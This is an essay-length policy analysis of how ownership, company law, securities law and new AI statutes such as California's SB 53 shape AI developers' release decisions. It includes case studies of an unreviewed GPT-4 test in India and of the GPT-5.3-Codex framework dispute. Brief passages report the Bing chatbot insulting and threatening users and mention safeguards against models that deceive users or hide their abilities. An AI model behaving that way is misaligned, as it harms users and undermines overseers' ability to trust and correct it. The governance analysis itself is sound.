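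The fund also owns shares in the developer's rivals. If they gain half of the business the developer loses to the delay, the delay costs the fund $250 million and the break-even point falls to about 0.17 percentage points. These figures are invented. An index fund still ignores harm to people who own no shares, but its interests are closer to the public's than those of an investor who holds shares in only one company.

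The funds' voting records don't show this caution. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it voted on at US companies in the year to June 2024, and BlackRock supported about 4%. Vanguard again supported none the following year. Its managers said, sometimes correctly, that many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did.

A more basic reason is that savers would bear the loss from a disaster, while the fund manager collects only a small fee. At 0.03% a year, $145 billion of savings brings in $43.5 million. Lowering the chance of losing that income by 0.34 percentage points is worth about $150,000 a year to the manager, enough to hire only a few people qualified to judge a biology trial. Managers also have political reasons for restraint. In late 2024 Texas and other states sued all three, accusing them of using their shareholdings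 to hold back coal production.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, backed the Apple proposal. It invests the country's own money, so it doesn't have to compete for clients. One vote for a report is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a fund's owners influence its votes as much as its portfolio does.

### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established a joint process for reviewing models, before either company had published a framework and well before any law required such a process. Microsoft (2023) described it in a reply to the British government's request for AI safety policies. A model that reached the capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on needed a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in another product.

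In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. The users did not know which model they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, summarising a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, says OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

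The public learned about this only in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After looking again, it confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* also treats the episode as confirmed.

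OpenAI's directors did not hear about the breach from management either. According to press accounts, an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting in which Sam Altman had not brought it up. This was one of the incidents that made the directors doubt him before they dismissed him in 2023.

The launch required the Deployment Safety Board's approval, but Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, and its engineers could connect the two without asking anyone. An approval requirement is much stronger if the people who must approve also control something the launch needs. A developer could, for example, set up its systems so that engineers can't move a model to customer-facing servers until the safety committee releases a digital key.

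The test in India was small, and there is no public evidence that it seriously hurt anyone. The missing review is harder to excuse because the test might have been useful. The Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users after its wider release in February 2023, and reviewers who had studied the test results might have caught the problem beforehand.

Dispersed ownership may not be to blame for the test, even though no Microsoft shareholder was in a position to ask questions. There is no sign in the public record that the company's shareholders or directors knew about the test. A founder with 60% of the votes could also have been unaware of it, or could have ordered it herself.

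### What a founder can do for a costly promise

A controlling founder can survive a lot of investor anger, as Zuckerberg has at Meta. The company's virtual reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day, partly because Zuckerberg planned to keep spending on the division. A Microsoft chief executive who did the same would probably have had to worry about his job. Zuckerberg later laid off thousands of people, so he wasn't indifferent to the share price, but he kept the division going.

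An eight-week delay to the biology model would be tiny by comparison. If it cost the $800 million assumed earlier, Zuckerberg would bear about $104 million of that through his 13% stake. Elon Musk would have borne about $336 million through the 42% of SpaceX he held before its merger with xAI. Neither founder would have to fear dismissal for agreeing to the delay, but both would lose more money from it than almost any hired executive would.

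Google has made at least one costly decision on principle under founder control. In January 2010, after hackers in China attacked its systems, it announced that it would no longer censor its Chinese search results. Two months later it moved the service to Hong Kong. Co-founder Sergey Brin, who spent part of his childhood in the Soviet Union, had pushed for the change. China was then a small part of Google's revenue but an obvious source of future growth, and the two founders had enough votes to ignore shareholders who wanted the company to stay in mainland China.

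The best argument for founder control is that a promise to delay a dangerous model is more credible from someone who can't be fired for keeping it. Anthropic's founders now have some of this protection because they hold 50.1% of general votes.

### Who can hold the founder to it?

By 2018 Google was working on a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Page and Brin still had most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have stopped the project. Most Google employees learned about it from the press. Google eventually dropped it after staff protested and politicians asked questions.

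In 2018, after thousands of employees objected to a contract with the US military, Google published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Employees were angry and united enough to win that pledge, but they couldn't stop the company from removing it in February 2025.

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The press did not report the change until August 2025.

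The history of xAI's safety framework is similar. Stelling and colleagues compared the draft of February 2025 with the final version of August. xAI committed in the draft to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also included specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published the final version without the thresholds. It also released Grok 4 without the usual report on test results, although it had promised to share them.

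The draft was not final, and xAI may have had technical reasons for dropping its thresholds. But an amendment is suspicious when the looser rule comes after the model, as it did here. No other shareholder had the votes to object.

In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking crossed thresholds to release decisions. It rated Meta's whistleblower policy as reasonable but said that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta has also delayed a model, citing safety and security, so founder control doesn't always lead to the same behaviour.

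Alphabet is a less clear case because Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019. They remain directors and can together outvote all other shareholders, but a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. For most launches, its managers probably have about as much freedom as Microsoft's. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

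A government can impose limits on a founder that shareholders can't. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members Zuckerberg could not easily remove alone. He also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and a false certification could expose him personally to penalties. Critics, including two of the five commissioners, thought the settlement too weak, but it gave some directors protection from Zuckerberg that shareholders could not have secured by a vote.

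### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind tried to negotiate similar protection from its owner. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks earlier that year without agreeing.

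DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts the same year. Its researchers could have left, but they would have needed someone else to pay for their computing. Google could fairly argue that it had funded the laboratory for years and that a nearly independent DeepMind might withhold the results. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both, which brought his researchers closer to Google's products.

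Page and Brin had enough votes to insist on independence for DeepMind, whatever other shareholders thought, but DeepMind did not get it. This suggests that founder control does not reliably produce safety commitments that require sacrifice. It also suggests that a laboratory should secure its independence before it sells control, which DeepMind's founders did not do. OpenAI's nonprofit already had the power to choose the board when Microsoft invested, and Anthropic set up its trust while it was still a private company that investors were eager to fund.

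### Scores by type of owner

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance, which covers who makes and checks decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

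Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The score for board oversight averages two criteria: whether a committee of directors oversees decisions about risk, and whether a body outside the board does. OpenAI scored 90% on the first and 0% on the second, while Anthropic scored 25% and 75%. Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and xAI scored 0% on both, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind each scored 10% on one.

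The table groups the companies by owner. The averages are simple means of the published scores.

| Type of owner | Companies | Overall | Risk governance | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed shareholders | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | 17.3% | 23.0% | 1.7% |
| Controlling founders | Google DeepMind (Alphabet), Meta, xAI | 19.0% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Trust or nonprofit that chooses most directors | Anthropic, OpenAI | 33.5% | 42.0% | 47.5% |
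| Other | G42, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 13.3% | 18.3% | 12.5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score 16 points higher overall than the companies with dispersed shareholders, but board oversight makes up only 5% of the overall score and accounts for about 2.3 of those points. The rest come from things like more detailed tests and safeguards, which any company could write into its framework, whoever owned it. Anthropic also gets points directly for having a trust, under the criterion about a body outside the board, so the score partly measures the type of owner instead of its effect.

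Every dispersed company scored higher on risk governance than every founder-controlled one. The lowest score in the first group was Amazon's 21%, and the highest in the second was xAI's 16%. If ownership made no difference, the three dispersed companies would still take the top three places about one time in twenty, and one group or the other would take them about one time in ten. With several columns to compare, a result like this isn't very surprising.

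The individual scores also point to causes other than ownership. Microsoft scored highest for naming the executives responsible for each risk and for internal audit. Amazon led on protecting models from theft, and Nvidia on building attention to risk into daily work. These practices are common among large suppliers whose corporate customers ask about security and compliance. They concern managers and engineers, and all three companies wrote almost nothing about directors.

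The group averages depend partly on how Naver, a South Korean internet company, is classified. Its shares are also widely held, and its board or risk committee makes the final decision on risky models. Counting it with Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would raise that group's average for board oversight from 1.7% to 12.5% and lower the group's overall average to 15.5%. G42, an Emirati company, did well on risk governance, but there is some reason to be careful with its score because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework.

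### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, and xAI failed. On the Index's numerical scale, where a C is 2 and a B is 3, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.47, while the three founder-controlled developers averaged 1.33. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

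The Index doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, so it can't be used to compare founder control with dispersed ownership. The Index and Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, because both rely heavily on the same published frameworks. They disagree about Google DeepMind, which is clearly ahead of Meta in the Index but one point behind it in the other study. The Index gives credit for research and testing, while Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for vague promises. In the 2025 revision of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

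Both exercises measure documents more than conduct. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, and they point out that a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can score well. The Index covers some behaviour, such as Meta's treatment of former staff, but ten of its indicators concern how much information a company shares. Neither exercise could have detected the Indian test of GPT-4 while the test was still secret.

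The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Two of these companies answer to controlling founders, one to a nonprofit and one to a trust, and none of these arrangements kept the pledges intact.

Eight companies in three groups are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other differences between the companies. Anthropic's founders worried about AI risk before they designed its trust or its scaling policy, and that worry could explain both. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are older and sell mainly to businesses, while Meta sells advertising. Following one company through a change of control would be more informative, because it would show whether the company's framework and its record of keeping it changed too. Anthropic may eventually provide such a case,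 but its founders got their 50.1% only in November 2026.

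## What the law requires of directors and companies

If owners don't hold a developer to its framework, a court or regulator might. Company law is little help, because it mostly leaves directors free to delay or launch a model. Newer laws on AI and older laws on misleading statements are stricter.

### Why directors may choose safety

If a board holds the biology model back for eight weeks, at a hypothetical cost of $800 million, a stockholder who sues the directors will almost certainly lose. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted in good faith for the company. Judges don't reopen such a decision just because it turned out badly.

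The rule applies even when the directors' reasons have little to do with money. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the club's president refused to install lights for night games, which other teams played at a profit. The president thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court threw out the case, partly because a declining neighbourhood could hurt the club too.

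Directors can't abandon profit as a goal, however. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's controlling stockholders had adopted against eBay, a minority stockholder. They had argued that it protected a culture that put the community ahead of stockholders' returns. Directors of an ordinary company therefore need to justify caution by the company's long-term interests. This is easy when a model is dangerous, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers.

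Directors who launch the model get the same protection. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A stockholder who wants a director to pay for an unsafe launch must usually prove one of those two. (Not every developer is subject to Delaware law. Microsoft is a Washington company and SpaceX a Texas one.)

### The duty of oversight

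Bad faith includes making no effort to find out what the company is doing. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996), after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to maintain a system that brings such problems to their attention. It also warned that a claim for breach of this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff could win.

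Directors can be liable if they never set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases they must have known that they weren't doing their job, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

For more than twenty years, courts dismissed most of these claims at an early stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let one proceed. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The ruling treated food safety as "mission critical" for the company, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food inspectors' requirements, but the court held that this did not give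 the directors a reporting system of their own.

These suits are "derivative", meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money she wins. She must ask the board to sue first unless she can show that at least half of the directors couldn't decide impartially, for example because they probably face liability themselves. She needs internal documents to show this, but Senate Bill 21, the 2025 law that redefined controlling stockholders, also narrowed stockholders' right to inspect documents, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

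### Boeing before and after the crashes

Boeing had dispersed shareholders, and nearly all its directors were independent under the stock exchange's rules. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors and officers. In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let most of the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

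At that stage a judge has to assume that the stockholders' specific allegations are true. Zurn found that they described a board with no real system for overseeing safety:

- No committee of directors had responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk.
- The full board did not discuss safety regularly.
- Managers had no duty to bring safety problems to the board, so they chose what it heard. Employees' complaints did not reach it either.
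- After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not investigate for themselves.

According to JD Supra, the stockholders also alleged a misplaced focus on rapid production. The directors' independence did not help, because independent directors can't object to problems they aren't told about.

The parties settled in November 2021, before trial. The directors' insurers, not the directors, paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company also agreed to reforms, including a safety committee of independent directors, regular safety reports to the board and at least three directors with relevant expertise. Earlier that year, Boeing had agreed with US prosecutors to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation.

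In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, but this time the court dismissed the case, in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

By then the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The reforms that Boeing had accepted after the crashes thus supported the directors' defence. Directors had read about defective parts from a supplier, poor record-keeping and inexperienced workers. Zurn held that these reports were not warnings of continuing violations of the law or of a serious disaster ahead, and that managers were working on the problems.

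In the biology example, the two rulings give directors a strong reason to demand safety reports but little reason to act on a doubtful one. A board that never asks about dangerous capabilities resembles Boeing's board before the crashes. If a board receives a full report showing nine successes instead of five, discusses it and approves the launch, it is probably safe from liability even if the model later helps somebody make a pathogen. If it is told only that there was "no statistically significant uplift", its risk of liability is even lower, provided the directors honestly thought the reporting system worked.

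### Officers and the McDonald's ruling

Executives make most release decisions, and the Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that they, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Stockholders of McDonald's had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of committing some himself. The court ruled that officers must watch for serious problems in their own part of the business and report them upwards. A chief executive's duty extends to the whole company.

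Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the head of testing in the biology example would fall under this rule if they are officers. If one of them learned that the filters did not work and deliberately kept that from the board, a stockholder could have a claim. An officer who sincerely thought that the trial showed nothing would not be liable, because liability also requires bad faith.

The directors normally decide whether the company sues an officer. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the harassment, including by firing the head of human resources. A board that acts on a problem therefore protects itself and usually keeps control of any lawsuit against the officer.

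### Is breaking a framework breaking the law?

A developer does not break the law merely by breaking a purely voluntary framework. This matters because Delaware's courts distinguish sharply between breaking the law and taking a business risk. Zurn cites a 2022 ruling in which the court noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.

That case concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers broke into and used to reach thousands of its customers. Stockholders complained that the directors had neglected security, but the court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that the company had not broken a law requiring better security, and that how much to spend on preventing other people's crimes was a business decision. A developer whose model helped a criminal make a pathogen could use much the same argument.

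The argument is much weaker if a law requires the company to follow its framework. Delaware's courts treat a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit as disloyal, even if the profit is far larger than the fine. Knowingly breaking an AI law that carries only a small penalty could therefore expose directors to a much larger claim.

But the directors would have to know that they were breaking the law. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Yet a rule against releasing a model that gives "substantial help" is still open to interpretation after a law makes it binding. Directors who had read the trial as falling below the threshold could honestly say they thought the launch was lawful.

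### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the public's interests. They don't have to claim that every act of caution will make money for stockholders, as Craigslist's directors might have had to.

The law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance these interests. Under the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a decision satisfies their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Many sensible people would delay the biology model, and many others would launch it after a trial whose result could be due to chance, so a lawsuit against either decision would probably fail.

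Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest under these rules, so a director with $5 million in stock can weigh profit against safety like any other director. If a court found that she had struck the wrong balance but had no conflict of interest, the Delaware Code would not treat her error as bad faith or disloyalty under a charter provision that excuses directors from damages, unless the charter provided otherwise.

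A person whom a pathogen injured might sue the company under ordinary injury law, but only stockholders can sue the directors for giving safety too little weight, and they need a large enough stake:

| Company | Stake needed to sue over the balance | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing | 2% of its shares | $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic after listing | 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price |
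| OpenAI | 2% of its shares | $25 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion |

Stockholders can pool their shares to reach the minimum. Before the listing, a suit against Anthropic's directors would in practice have needed a backer such as Amazon or Google, or a group of founders or large funds. Now a modest pension fund could bring one. An investor who thinks Anthropic is too careful can also sue more easily, but the lenient standard makes either kind of suit hard to win.

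The law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Anthropic's directors could include safety test results in this report, but the law doesn't require them to. It also doesn't require an outside check, although the charter can.

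### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes an AI developer's safety framework legally binding. It applies in full to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its internal arrangements for making sure staff follow the framework. The developer sets the thresholds itself. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

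A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The biology model could clearly pose such a risk, unless the information it gives is already publicly available in much the same form.

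A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it, according to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). At the invented cost of $100 million a week, the developer saves $1 million by launching less than two hours earlier. Even if a court counted each of the 56 days as a separate violation, the fines would total $56 million at most, while the delay would cost $800 million. The fine alone won't change an executive's mind, but bad publicity and the risk of a claim against the directors might.

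The act also helps directors learn about safety concerns. A company may not punish employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, such as the biology testers, for giving the attorney general evidence of a violation or a catastrophic danger. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share their reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't set such a schedule.

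If the separate document that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes for legal purposes is looser than its voluntary framework, the company could break that framework and still comply with the duty to follow its own rules. The act narrows this gap by also banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. The ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith.

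A more basic problem is that nobody routinely checks whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Supporters describe the act as a first step. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents it as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology changes quickly, but also argues that California needs better independent assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents. This is a fair defence of the act as a source of information, but a weaker defence of it as a restraint on a launch three weeks away.

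### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A possible test of the act came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the safety report published with the model, describes this as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold and applied the rating as a precaution.

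The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its Preparedness Framework. The group said a "High" cybersecurity rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving users or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before the release. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

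The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure of this, because an earlier and weaker model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of independent work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. This is the weakest part of its defence, because OpenAI assumed that the model was dangerous when the evidence on hacking was uncertain, but made the opposite assumption when the evidence on independence was uncertain, and so did not need the safeguards.

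OpenAI may still be right about what it meant when it wrote the rule, and it disclosed its reading in the system card. But it published that reading with the launch instead of amending the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, found the original wording unambiguous. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because the act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow the framework.

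The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action or formal clearance had become public by mid-November 2026. In a related complaint in July, critics told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model then in internal use appeared to have reached the framework's higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The dispute also shows how SB 53 could make frameworks worse by making them vaguer. Lawyers will tend to prefer words like "appropriate" and "sufficient" because a developer can lose in court if it breaks a precise rule, whereas it can usually find a reading of a vague rule that fits what it did. The act requires a framework to cover certain subjects but sets no minimum level of precision.

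### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have adopted similar or stronger rules. The table shows their status in November 2026, along with two voluntary measures from that autumn.

| Measure | Status | Main addition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Duty to follow a published framework | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reports of incidents | State attorney general |
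| Illinois, SB 315 | Ban on false statements from January 2027; most other duties from January 2028 | Yearly independent audits | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Large fines and power to restrict a model | European Commission |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody |
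| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Made in September 2026 | Outside testers inside the company | Nobody |

New York's RAISE Act is mostly modelled on SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have let the state challenge a launch directly, even if the developer's own framework allowed it, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

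Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices. The auditors' full reports will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and the developer will publish a redacted summary. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also included audits, but SB 53 did not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

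An outside auditor could catch a misleading summary of the biology trial, but the audits don't begin until 2028. They check whether a developer has followed its framework, so if the framework is vague, an auditor may have to accept the executives' interpretation of "substantial".

Federal policy could weaken all three state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

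The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and go ahead with the model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. They also agree to assign oversight of these risks to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, which is more than any of the three US states requires.

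Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the underlying legal duties either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the law.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a full year of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. That is more than the hypothetical $800 million cost of the delay, so the threat of a fine could deter an executive who thinks only about money from launching. But if she doubted that the Commission would notice and put the chance of a maximum fine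 below 40%, she would still expect launching to cost less than waiting.

### Misleading investors and customers

Most of the AI laws punish a developer for failing to do what it promised, but its liability under securities law for misleading investors about what it does can be far larger. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. If the prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, or is misleading because it leaves something out, buyers can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors are also liable unless they made a reasonable investigation.

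Anthropic offered about 980 million shares at $83 each, worth roughly $81 billion in total. If the prospectus had misdescribed the company's safety practices and the share price fell by 10% when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. A risk of that size may have encouraged Anthropic to admit in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a prospectus can be misleading if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, a developer might write that it believes its model gives no significant help with pathogens, without mentioning that this belief rests on a test with 60 volunteers and a very wide margin of error. Investors might then have a claim even if the executives sincerely believed the statement.

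Outside a public offering, investors who sue generally have to show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. This rule also covers private sales of shares, so OpenAI is already subject to it. Listed companies are sued under it more often, because they make regular public reports and a falling share price gives many investors a reason to sue.

Boeing's case shows how liability for misleading investors differs from the duty of oversight. In 2022 the company paid $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle federal charges that after the crashes they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Neither admitted wrongdoing. In September 2024, after the door plug blew off, a federal judge let a securities class action go ahead. It was still pending when the oversight suit failed two years later.

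General promises are harder to enforce than specific factual claims. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court saw the code as aspirational, not as a claim that everybody was obeying it. A court would probably treat a developer's statement that it "takes safety seriously" the same way, but it could find a factual claim such as "We tested this model's filters before release" to be false.

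A company can also avoid liability by warning investors that it may relax its safeguards if a rival gets ahead. If it later does so, they would have little basis for claiming it misled them. Securities law exists to protect investors, and an honest warning does that without making the model any safer.

Consumer protection law covers promises to customers, and public officials can enforce it without owning shares. The Florida Attorney General has sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so the Foundation has to defend itself too. But a company can also satisfy consumer law by promising less.

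### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible, and a board committee would be new for several of the companies, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory would break no law by launching the biology model against its auditor's advice.

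Earlier that month, Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working alongside the testers could see the nine and the five before the launch, while an annual auditor or an attorney general probably would not. But the evaluators would need permission to speak to the directors, and the pledges don't give them the power to stop a release.

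The companies could make these promises enforceable by writing them into the frameworks they publish under SB 53. If Anthropic's SB 53 framework required embedded evaluators to report to the board before each launch, skipping that report would violate California law. That violation would also be much easier to prove than one that depended on the meaning of "substantial". The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

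## What companies did when safety was costly

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta restricted, delayed or paused work on AI models and gave safety as the reason. Executives and senior staff announced and explained these decisions. No public account so far describes a director voting on, requesting or objecting to any of them.

Companies have more reason to publicise a cautious decision than a launch that one of their own staff opposed. A list of announced delays would therefore make them look more careful than they are, so the table also includes three releases that went ahead despite testers' doubts, a missing report or an admitted weakness. The dollar figures are rough estimates.

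| Date | Decision | Framework rule cited | Who announced or explained it | Likely cost of caution | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report | None | Google | About three weeks' wait | Google publishes the report in April |
| April 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts | None | OpenAI | Probably small | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
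| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | None | Anthropic | About two months of general sales | A safer version follows in June |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI slows work on Astra | "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | OpenAI | Perhaps $200 million | OpenAI releases Astra on 3 September |
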